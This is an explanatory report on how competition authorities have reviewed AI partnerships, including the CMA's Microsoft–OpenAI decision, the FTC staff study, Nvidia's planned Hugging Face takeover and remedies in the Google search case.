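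The arrangement changed on 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision. Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to give Microsoft the first chance to supply new compute but could buy any shortfall elsewhere. Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI could build additional capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States.

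Despite these changes, Microsoft remained the only supplier of compute for OpenAI's API. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Stargate is ambiguous evidence because it reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, but OpenAI had needed waivers from Microsoft to pursue it. The CMA accepted that the new terms made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft but still concluded that Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

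### Intellectual property

Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to use it too. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The contracts also included consent provisions, which can give a partner a say in a developer's dealings with others even if the partner has no voting rights.

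Early in the inquiry, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the CMA similar accounts of these provisions. The CMA redacted the accounts, but its next sentence begins with "However" and refers to "numerous instances" in the internal documents, so the documents presumably did not support them.

In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company seems to have built its own product on OpenAI's API instead. The CMA includes the episode in its evidence of Microsoft's influence, but doesn't state in the public version of its decision that Microsoft stopped the collaboration. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI decided not to pursue something else, which the CMA does not identify.

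OpenAI could also act against Microsoft's interests. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said was aimed directly at Microsoft's own business customers. In May 2024 it announced ChatGPT features for Google Drive as well as for Microsoft's competing product. Microsoft, which obviously wanted the CMA to find that OpenAI was independent, submitted both examples, but the launches were public and easy to verify. OpenAI's deal to put ChatGPT features on Apple devices is weaker evidence, because Microsoft seems to have been content with it and so had little reason to try to stop it.

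### OpenAI's changed account and the missing evidence

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, so for a while Microsoft acknowledged more influence over OpenAI than OpenAI did. OpenAI stressed that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products.

In September 2024 OpenAI gave a very different account. It described Microsoft's position on five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. It also said that it wanted to honour the commercial deal Microsoft had made when it first invested. The CMA redacted the names of all five inputs and most of what OpenAI wrote about them.

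OpenAI did not publicly explain the change. Its interests had probably shifted, because it was seeking more compute and planning a restructuring that affected Microsoft's stake. A regulator's attention to its dependence on Microsoft could have helped it in negotiating both. The second account therefore calls for some caution, but it deserves more weight than the original denial because OpenAI supported it with examples and documents, and the CMA found similar evidence in Microsoft's own files.

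The deletions also make the reasons against the CMA's conclusion much harder for outsiders to check than the reasons for it. Most of the evidence for OpenAI's independence consists of public events, such as new investors, product launches and the January 2025 announcement, while most of the evidence for Microsoft's influence comes from confidential contracts and internal messages. The companies may have had good grounds for keeping their commercial terms secret, but nobody outside the case can tell how close the decision was.

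### Why the CMA found influence but not control

The CMA acknowledges that there is no clear line between de facto control and strong material influence. It concluded that Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own, but could not dictate OpenAI's plans. OpenAI had found new investors, obtained compute from other suppliers and pursued deals with other companies. The CMA therefore found that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence", which left it in the same legal category it had been in since 2019. Macfarlanes concludes that concrete examples of a developer acting against its investor's interests will be important in future cases.

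The CMA asked whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI at the time of the decision, and it gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. It did not rule on whether Microsoft had control earlier, such as in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI had less outside funding and Microsoft still had exclusivity. The case for control would have been stronger then, but it would probably still have been difficult to prove, because the board had dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft.

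The CMA did not decide whether the partnership was good or bad for competition. Its concerns had included Microsoft restricting rivals' access to OpenAI's models, but it had no power to pursue them once it found no change of control. It said that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean there were no competition concerns. It also left open whether the deal met the UK size tests.

### Three other partnerships

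The CMA examined three other AI partnerships in 2024 and found that it lacked jurisdiction over each. It set out its reasons in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* and *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Alphabet is Google's parent company.

| Partnership and decision date | Main terms | Why the CMA had no jurisdiction |
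|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, 17 May 2024 | €15 million in convertible bonds, worth less than 1% of Mistral if converted; a compute commitment; non-exclusive distribution | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 27 September 2024 | $4 billion, convertible into non-voting shares; non-exclusive compute, distribution and licensing | Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, the threshold at the time, and the companies' combined share of supply was below 25%; material influence left undecided |
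| Google and Anthropic, 19 November 2024 | Non-voting shares and convertible debt; non-exclusive compute and distribution | No material influence; Anthropic also failed the turnover test, and the CMA left share of supply undecided |

In the Mistral case, the CMA explained that a compute contract might give the supplier material influence over a developer's commercial policy only if it makes the developer sufficiently dependent on the supplier. Relevant signs include exclusivity that locks the developer in and terms that restrict how it commercialises its technology. Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI had features of both kinds. Mistral, by contrast, got most of its compute from other suppliers and did not need Microsoft's consent for its decisions.

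Some observers thought even this went too far. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* describes the dependency test as vague enough to cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer, and warns that it could discourage investment. The test is hard to apply in advance because no set share of a developer's compute counts as dependence. But the CMA seems to apply it fairly cautiously. It found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, even though Google was a major supplier, an investor and a competitor.

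In that case, the CMA gave weight to Anthropic's use of several cloud providers and investors. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, Google supplied part of the rest, and both were among its investors. Google had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly on technical matters. The CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

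The case also depended partly on chance. Google's consultation rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking at Amazon. An authority that relies on press reports to find deals can easily miss such a letter.

The CMA closed Amazon's case solely because the deal did not meet the size tests. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, although Amazon too had consultation rights, along with a right to notice of any potential change of control over Anthropic in time to make a counteroffer. This open question matters more as Anthropic grows, because a later investment by Amazon could pass the size tests. If Amazon already had material influence in 2024, the CMA could review the new deal only if it gave Amazon a higher level of control. If Amazon did not have it then, the CMA could review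 the new deal if it gave Amazon material influence.

### How the terms have changed since

Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their partnership twice since the decision. Microsoft (2025) announced the first revision in October 2025, when OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose and can issue ordinary shares. This replaced Microsoft's capped share of profits with a large equity stake. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation still controls the business, as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft (2026) announced the second revision in April 2026.

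| Term | At the CMA's decision, March 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | Capped share of profits | About 27%, valued at roughly $135 billion | About 27% |
| New compute | Right of first refusal for Microsoft | No right of first refusal; OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Sale of models through the API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, though new products normally appear on Azure first |
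| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, with AGI carved out | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products run to 2032, including models built after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | In both directions | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI |

The October 2025 terms weakened Microsoft's position in some ways and strengthened it in others. OpenAI became free to buy new compute from anyone, but it also promised Microsoft a very large amount of future business. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights, gained access to technology that the old licence had excluded, and became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Under the earlier terms, there would have been major consequences for Microsoft if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, so the companies agreed that an independent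 panel must verify any such declaration.

The April 2026 revision removed most of the remaining exclusivity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the products it resells. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a cap, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). These payments no longer depend on whether anyone has achieved AGI. Microsoft also keeps its 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

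Amazon, one of Microsoft's main cloud rivals, has since invested $50 billion in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, completing the investment by the end of July 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to the end of September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. This revenue gives Microsoft a strong reason to use whatever influence it has, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft controls OpenAI, because a supplier can depend heavily on a customer that is free to leave.

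### Whether a new review could begin

The CMA's decision covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI "in its current form", so the CMA could still review later changes. But a new merger inquiry looks unlikely under the present terms.

The main obstacle is still that the CMA would have to show de facto control. A 27% stake would normally be strong evidence of material influence, but that would again not be enough. Most of the changes since March 2025 suggest that Microsoft has less control, because OpenAI can use any cloud, sell its models through Microsoft's rivals and take money from Amazon. The foundation's continued control of OpenAI also makes de facto control by Microsoft harder to show.

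The deadline is another obstacle. If the four months ran from the public announcements, the CMA had until February 2026 to refer the October 2025 changes and until August to refer the April changes. It might have longer if the companies had kept an important term secret.

The CMA could investigate a future deal that moved Microsoft to a higher level of control, such as one giving it a majority of the votes or the right to choose most of the directors. A new exclusive contract would be a harder case, since Microsoft had exclusivity for years without the CMA finding control. If Microsoft sold enough of its stake to lose material influence and later regained that influence, the CMA could presumably treat this as a new acquisition, and would then need to prove only the lowest level of control.

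The CMA could in principle have examined Amazon's investment as a separate merger, because Amazon had no earlier influence over OpenAI that would have raised the threshold for review. But a 5% stake is far below the 15% at which the CMA normally considers a review, so it would have had to rely on Amazon's commercial contracts with OpenAI to show influence. If Amazon completed the deal in July 2026 and its main terms were public by then, the CMA's four-month time limit expired that November.

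The CMA is more likely to bring a new case under its conduct powers, which it is already using to investigate Microsoft, because they do not require a change of control. Macfarlanes expected the CMA to revisit rivals' access to AI models if it used these powers to investigate cloud services.

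## How a partnership could harm competition

The CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI without assessing whether the partnership harmed competition. The best public evidence on that question is the FTC staff study of January 2025, whose analysis did not depend on whether any company had gained control of its partner.

Most of the suspected harms arise because the partner has several businesses. A cloud company that invests in a developer also sells compute to that developer's competitors, competes with other clouds to sell models, and usually trains its own models. It may therefore be willing to lose money in one business if it gains more in another.

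### The FTC staff study

The Commission carried out the study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions about their business. It chose the three partnerships because press reports suggested they were the largest. According to public figures that FTC staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, which was more than Google had invested.

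The orders covered the contracts as well as documents on each partner's influence over product launches, prices and hiring. According to the documents, at least some of the companies had considered that the partner might eventually buy the developer outright.

Staff then listed three "areas to watch". The partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get compute and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for the developer to switch cloud providers, and give the partner sensitive information that its rivals lack. Staff did not conclude that any of this had happened on a scale that reduced competition, or that anyone had broken the law. To measure the effect on competition, they would have needed evidence from companies outside the study.

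The Commission voted 5–0 to publish the report, according to the FTC, but two commissioners dissented from the part about areas to watch. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

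Ferguson warned that hasty regulation could strangle AI or drive it abroad, but he also said the FTC had to prevent large technology companies from controlling AI innovators "in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, valued the detail about the contracts and thought it left no doubt that the three cloud companies play a significant role in shaping AI markets. She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between such companies could restrict free speech, for example through requirements about how AI products treat certain views.

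The dissent is fair as a criticism of the report's predictions, which staff themselves hedged heavily. It is weaker against passages that quote internal documents about past events, such as a cloud company turning away start-ups for lack of chips. But Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later, so his doubts carried more weight than a dissent usually does. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) called the report's significance uncertain, because the new administration's emphasis on AI innovation seemed to be changing the FTC's priorities.

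### Withholding a model from rival clouds

A partner that can steer a developer could stop it from selling its models through other clouds, or make it release them there later or in a weaker version. Businesses that want the model would then have to use the partner's cloud. The partner would gain some cloud customers, but the developer would lose customers who would rather keep their current cloud and use a different model.

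A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile for the partner. Consider the customers who currently buy the model through a rival cloud. Let *D* be the fraction of them who would move to the partner's cloud if they could no longer get the model elsewhere. Let *c* be the profit margin that the partner earns on cloud services for each customer who moves, *m* the margin that the developer earns on the model for each customer, and *a* the partner's share of the developer's profit. Withholding the model pays if

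*D* × *c* > *a* × *m* × (1 − *D*)

The left side is the partner's gain in cloud business, and the right side is its share of the profit the developer loses on customers who stay where they are. The developer loses nothing on customers who move, because they still buy the model.

Suppose that *c* is $30 and *m* is $40. These numbers are invented, and the real margins are confidential. A partner with a 27% share, which is Microsoft's current stake in OpenAI, profits from withholding if more than about 26% of the customers would move. A partner that owns the whole developer profits only if more than about 57% would move.

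If there are 100 such customers and 40 of them would move, the partner and the full owner reach opposite decisions:

| | Partner with 27% that can steer the developer | Full owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in cloud margin (40 × $30) | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Share of the lost model margin (60 × $40 = $2,400) | $648 | $2,400 |
| Net result | $552 gain | $1,200 loss |

The minority partner makes a net gain because the developer's other shareholders bear $1,752 of the loss, whereas a full owner would bear all of it. So a company that controls a developer but owns only part of it can have more reason to harm rivals than one that owns it entirely.

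Analyzing how a partnership could harm competition requires separating the right to profits from the power to make decisions, which usually come together in a takeover. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) based its analysis of minority stakes on that distinction. Hunold and Schluetter describe later research on suppliers and customers, which found that foreclosure may arise when a partial owner has full control but only limited rights to profit.

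A partner without control can't act on this incentive alone. A developer that makes its own decisions would refuse exclusivity, because it would lose $2,400 while the extra cloud business went to the partner. The partner could offer to pay for exclusivity, but with 40 customers moving it gains only $1,200, too little to cover the developer's loss. Paying makes sense only if more than 57% of customers would move, which is also the point at which a full owner would withhold the model. Lack of control therefore removes the danger that a partner will foreclose rivals at the other shareholders' expense, but the two companies can still agree on exclusivity when it benefits them jointly.

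The dangerous combination of a small stake and a lot of control is unusual, because control normally comes with shares. AI partnerships may be an exception, since a developer may have to defer to the company that supplies its compute, however few shares it holds. With a 5% stake, the break-even point in the example would fall to about 6%.

Levy, Spiegel and Gilo (2018), in *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure*, found that whether it is profitable to buy a partial stake and then foreclose rivals depends crucially on who owned the target beforehand and how it is governed. *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership* concludes that a partial owner's incentive to foreclose rivals can be higher than a full owner's, equal to it or lower, depending on how easily the partial owner can extract the target's profits. For instance, a partner that overcharges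 a developer for compute collects some of the developer's profit that way, so it loses more than its shareholding suggests when the developer loses customers.

The formula also leaves out several things that would discourage a partner. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a cap, so losing an OpenAI customer could cost Microsoft more than its 27% stake implies. Rival clouds could respond by promoting other models or cutting prices. Customers who stay with those clouds would give a competing developer more money to spend on its next model.

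The risk to competition from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI now looks fairly small. Microsoft may have had an incentive to harm competition, but the CMA did not find that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and Microsoft has since given up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Amazon, which owns about 5% of OpenAI and runs a rival cloud, would also have good reason to object if OpenAI went back to selling only through Microsoft.

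### Withholding compute or chips from rival developers

A cloud company could also harm its partner's competitors by refusing them compute, charging them more or making them wait. Normally it would lose sales, but when chips are scarce it can sell the same capacity to someone else, so it loses almost nothing by refusing a customer.

Chips were scarce when these partnerships expanded. In late 2023, developers reported waiting several months to rent AI chips from the large clouds. One of the partners in the FTC study wrote that year that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods but couldn't commit to long contracts. According to another internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which was "driving hoarding behavior".

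These documents are evidence that start-ups went without compute, but not that a cloud company refused them to protect its partner. Any supplier short of chips might prefer customers who sign large, long contracts. A start-up lacks compute either way, but an authority would have a much stronger case if the supplier had turned away a competitor that offered to pay as much as the partner did.

High-performance chips are still scarce. PYMNTS reports that the scarcity has intensified competition for them among cloud providers, and that European regulators have begun examining possible bottlenecks in the supply chain.

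Exclusive purchasing can also harm rival clouds. If a developer promises to buy all its compute from its partner, those rivals lose one of the few customers large enough to justify building a huge data centre. They may then expand more slowly, which leaves other developers with fewer suppliers. FTC staff thought the seriousness of this harm would depend partly on what substitutes were available. OpenAI's later deals with Oracle and others suggest that large new suppliers can appear, although OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to use them.

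Engineers are another scarce input. One company in the study said that scaling frontier models was "primarily about money and compute" but also depended strongly on talent. Staff left open whether partnerships would concentrate that talent in a few companies. Partnerships seem unlikely to do so more than high salaries do, because they normally leave the developer's staff where they are, unlike deals to hire a start-up's team.

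### Lock-in

Spending commitments make it expensive for a developer to leave its partner's cloud. According to press reports that FTC staff cite, Anthropic agreed in September 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. A developer with such a contract can use other clouds, but if it moves too much of its work, it must pay for capacity it no longer needs. It may also need to stay with the partner to get more investment later.

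Moving to another cloud is slow even when the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to transfer its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still doing so in December 2020, 17 months later. Chips make moving harder because much of the software that controls them works with only one manufacturer's products. Nvidia's CUDA software runs only on Nvidia chips, and Amazon's equivalent runs only on Amazon's. Amazon offers its AI chips only through its own cloud, so a developer that relies on them must also change chips if it leaves that cloud.

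A developer that can't easily leave its cloud provider is in a weak position to negotiate prices, and other clouds have little chance of winning its business. Staff also pointed out that the terms come as a package. It was unclear whether developers could have obtained the money and compute without the long commitments, so signing doesn't prove that a developer was happy with each term.

Still, lock-in has been weaker than one might have expected from the contracts. Anthropic uses both Amazon and Google, and OpenAI has moved from a single supplier to several. But these two developers are among the industry's most sought-after customers, and a smaller one would have much less power to renegotiate.

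### Access to a rival's sensitive information

Cloud companies receive technical and commercial information from the AI developers they partner with, which is a concern because they also compete with those developers. One cloud company in the FTC study noted internally that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. Another document described a risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

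Copying can harm competition by reducing the reward for research. If a developer expects its partner to copy a new training method within months, it has less reason to spend money on finding one. Sharing commercial information can also harm competition, because a partner that knows which of the developer's products sell best can concentrate on competing with those and time its own launches accordingly.

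Developers with no partnership face a version of this problem. The large cloud companies run marketplaces that offer other companies' models alongside their own. Microsoft had nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue in May 2024. At least one of the three companies tracked how often customers used its own models compared with others, and used this information in business decisions.

The harm depends largely on who inside the cloud company sees the developer's data. If the engineers who train the cloud company's own models never see the developer's methods or customer data, most of the danger disappears. In a post about the study, the FTC listed how these companies share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams as an open question.

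Shared knowledge can also increase competition. One partner wrote that it risked falling behind if it waited for its own models to mature, and that by working with a developer it could "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining models. If that partner then builds a good frontier model, customers have one more company to choose from, though the developer that taught it may be worse off.

### The loss of an independent developer

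A partnership might also remove a competitor from the market while leaving both companies in business. The partner may decide not to build a frontier model because it already has access to one. In the FTC study, executives at one cloud company agreed that it did not make sense to "double-spend" on generative AI, given what the company had invested in its partner. If that company would otherwise have trained a competitive model, the partnership left the market with one fewer developer.

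Alternatively, the developer may stop competing with its partner, for example by avoiding products that the partner already sells. This requires the partner to have some influence over the developer. But even a passive stake can soften competition, as Salop and O'Brien explain. If a company owns 15% of a rival and takes a customer from it, the company loses 15% of the profit the rival would have made on that customer. It therefore has slightly less reason to cut its prices or improve its product. The effect is small when the stake is small or when few of the customers the company wins come from that rival.

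Proving that a partnership caused such a loss is difficult because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work itself. This could be evidence that the partnership was keeping a capable competitor out of the market, or that it had made Microsoft capable in the first place. Because frontier models have such high fixed costs, the market might have supported only a few developers even without the partnership.

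Events since then have been somewhat reassuring. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all still develop models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with their partners for business customers.

### The benefits of partnerships

Partnerships also have benefits, as the CMA accepts. The most obvious is access to compute. In 2020 Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use and described it as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. The partners' engineers also help fix the failures that are common when a company runs models at this scale.

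Partnerships can also bring models to customers sooner. A business that already uses Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud can add a partner's model without finding a new supplier, and the cloud company can put a frontier model into its products without first training its own.

Some of the benefits reach the chip market. Developers help their partners design AI chips, and one company in the study estimated that this had improved its chips' performance for the price. At least one cloud company also wanted to keep a leading developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips. If partnerships help Amazon and Google build good alternatives to Nvidia, they may increase competition where the industry needs it most.

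A benefit should count in a partnership's favour only if the companies could not have achieved it with less restrictive terms. OpenAI has continued to obtain large amounts of compute since Microsoft's exclusivity ended, so exclusivity was probably unnecessary for securing compute by 2025. It may have been necessary in 2019, when OpenAI had little revenue and Microsoft was taking a considerable risk. A restriction can therefore stop being justified years before the contract ends.

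### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's planned takeover of Hugging Face, the open-source AI platform, is the best current test of these theories. Nvidia announced the deal on 3 September 2026 and expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. It will pay shareholders $11.9 billion and spend up to $1 billion to retain staff, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and has over 18 million developers as users.

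The US Department of Justice is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Two anonymous sources described these questions. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026). By 29 October, the department had not publicly challenged the deal or announced a "second request" for information.

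The inquiry runs alongside a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials in that investigation are asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Such offers would use Nvidia's control over one scarce product to win sales of others.

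The worry about Hugging Face is that Nvidia could make the platform work better with its own chips than with those of AMD, Google or Amazon. Developers who choose a model there might then find it easiest to run it on Nvidia hardware and become dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software.

Full ownership does little to reduce this incentive. Nvidia would bear the whole loss if users left Hugging Face, but the platform's annual revenue is only $150 million. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Nvidia earned a margin of $100 on each customer who switched to its chips and lost $1 on each one who left the platform. Favouring its own chips would then be profitable even if only about 1% of the affected customers switched.

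Nvidia's ability to do this is less certain. Anyone can copy most open models to another site, so developers could leave if Hugging Face became noticeably worse for other chips. Nvidia would then have damaged a platform it paid nearly $13 billion for. Nvidia seems more likely to favour its own chips subtly, such as by releasing new tools for them a few months before the versions for other chips.

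In Europe, ten civil society organisations have asked competition authorities to investigate the deal. In a letter that Bologa quotes, they warn that Europe could replace its dependence on a few companies' models with dependence on Nvidia's chips. That is a reasonable concern, but the European Commission could probably examine the deal only if a member state referred it.

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects this promise to become the central issue in the reviews. Nvidia could keep the platform free and publish all of its code while still making it work best on Nvidia's chips, so the commitment to support other chips is more valuable than the commitment to openness, and harder to check.

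Nvidia made similar promises about earlier purchases. It said that Run:ai's software would become open source, and that it would keep access open to SchedMD's software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Nvidia bought SchedMD in 2025. The Open Markets Institute, a campaign group, urged officials in *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* not to be misled by the Run:ai promise, arguing that technology companies often use the term "open source" in ways that reinforce their power. How Nvidia treats competing chips at those two companies would be better evidence than a new pledge, which it could abandon after the purchase unless an authority made it a binding condition.

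## What an authority can order, and the plan to make Google sell its Anthropic stake

An authority that finds harm to competition can turn a promise like Nvidia's into a binding order, or seek a much stronger remedy. In Britain the CMA can impose a remedy itself, while the American agencies have to persuade a court or reach a settlement. None of the partnership reviews described so far led to an order. The closest example is the monopoly case over Google's search engine, in which the US Department of Justice (DOJ) at one point asked a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic.

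### Notice, information barriers and board rights

The mildest remedy is prior notice, which requires the partner to tell the authority before it invests in a developer again, and then wait. The developer keeps its money and compute, and may notice no difference until its next funding round, which could take a month longer.

According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the DOJ asked in the search case for a rule that would have required Google to report any new stake in, or partnership with, a company that controls a generative AI product, however small the deal. Google would then have had to wait 30 days. The rule would have covered purchases of non-voting shares, which American companies do not normally have to report.

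Big investments are hard to hide, so an authority can check compliance fairly easily. Side agreements are harder to spot, as the CMA found with Google's consultation rights at Anthropic. Even when an authority has notice of a deal, it still needs a legal case to stop it.

An information barrier keeps a developer's secrets from the people inside the partner who could use them to compete. Amazon, for example, might have to stop the engineers who train its own models from seeing Anthropic's code, sales figures or plans for compute. Anthropic would carry on almost as before, though technical help might slow down if Amazon could no longer lend it engineers who also work on competing models. An independent monitor could inspect access logs and staff lists, but these wouldn't show what engineers tell each other in conversation, and an engineer who already knows a training method can't unlearn it.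 A barrier is also of little use if the partner already has a licence to the same technology, as several partners in the FTC study did.

An authority can easily order a partner to give up its board seat, observer seat or consultation rights, and can easily check that it has. As soon as those rights end, the developer's directors can discuss their plans without the partner in the room. This helps only if the partner's influence comes from those rights, and in AI partnerships it often doesn't. Microsoft kept a lot of influence over OpenAI after giving up its observer seat, partly because it still supplied compute.

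### Exclusivity and duties to supply

Ending exclusivity matters more to a developer, which could immediately start negotiating with other clouds. Moving takes longer, as OpenAI's transfer to Microsoft's cloud showed. The authority can read the new contracts, and rival clouds have good reason to complain if the partner breaks the rules. When this remedy fails, it is usually because the partner keeps the developer's business through a large spending commitment instead.

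A duty to supply goes further, because it requires a company to deal with its competitors. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the search case requires Google to offer search results to qualifying competitors, on a five-year licence and on financial terms no worse than other customers get. AI chatbots often look up web pages before they answer, and Google had once declined OpenAI's request for a partnership to supply search results to ChatGPT. The judge widened the definition of a competitor so that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could qualify.

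Such a duty needs a lot of supervision. A competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its American queries in the first year, and the limit then falls to give the competitor a reason to build its own search technology. Google must provide equivalent speed and reliability. Competitors must submit audits of their use, and a committee of five technical experts advises the government on security standards and on who qualifies. In October 2026, ten months after the judgment, Google complained to the court that the government wanted measures beyond what the judge had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

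Sharing compute would be harder still. Google can send the same search results to ten companies at little extra cost, but two developers can't use the same chip at the same time. If an authority ordered Microsoft to supply OpenAI's competitors while chips were scarce, OpenAI might immediately have less compute for its own training. Officials would have to decide how much each company gets and at what price, and Microsoft could technically comply while offering the competitors its oldest chips. A duty to supply models would be more like sharing search results, since serving another customer costs much less than training the model.

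### Selling the stake or stopping the deal

When a partner sells its stake, the partner receives the proceeds and the developer gets a new shareholder. The developer's bank balance does not change, and its cloud contract continues unless the order also ends it. The authority needs to check only that the sale took place and that the buyer is independent.

A sale can backfire if the partner keeps its influence over the developer through compute. In the earlier example of a cloud company that withholds a developer's model from rival clouds, the company bears part of the developer's loss only because it owns shares in the developer. If it had the same power but no shares, it would profit if any of the affected customers switched to its cloud. An authority that orders a sale therefore also has to address the partner's other sources of control.

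Prohibition is the strongest remedy. If the authority acts before the deal is completed, the developer does not get the money and must find another investor or train a smaller model. If the companies have already completed the deal, they have to separate staff, data and software that they may have spent months combining. An authority can easily see whether the deal has gone ahead, but may find it much harder to tell whether the companies have replaced it with contracts to much the same effect.

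### The proposal to sell Google's AI investments

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default. In November, the DOJ and a group of states proposed many remedies, including that Google sell its investments in AI companies and make no new ones. Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* explains the DOJ's argument that these companies could become competitors in search, so Google's investments in them could further entrench its monopoly.

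Anthropic objected to the plan in February 2025. In a filing that MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* quotes, it warned that a "forced, expedited sale" could lower its market value and make it harder to raise money. It also predicted an "unjustified windfall" for its larger competitors, which it said included OpenAI, Meta and Google's own Gemini. It told the court the proposal had "blindsided" it, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025).

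The DOJ objected that Anthropic had known of the possibility since October and that there was no longer time to question its witness or obtain its documents before the hearing, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*.

But in March the DOJ dropped the proposal and asked for prior notice instead. It said that evidence gathered for the hearing showed a ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", according to VOA's *US drops antitrust case against Google over AI, not Chrome*, a Reuters report.

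The DOJ did not say publicly what that evidence was. Politics may also have mattered, because President Trump had taken office between the two proposals. Mintz calls the withdrawal the first concrete sign that the new administration would scrutinise AI less closely than the old one. But the DOJ kept its demand that Google sell its Chrome browser, so it was still willing to break up Google.

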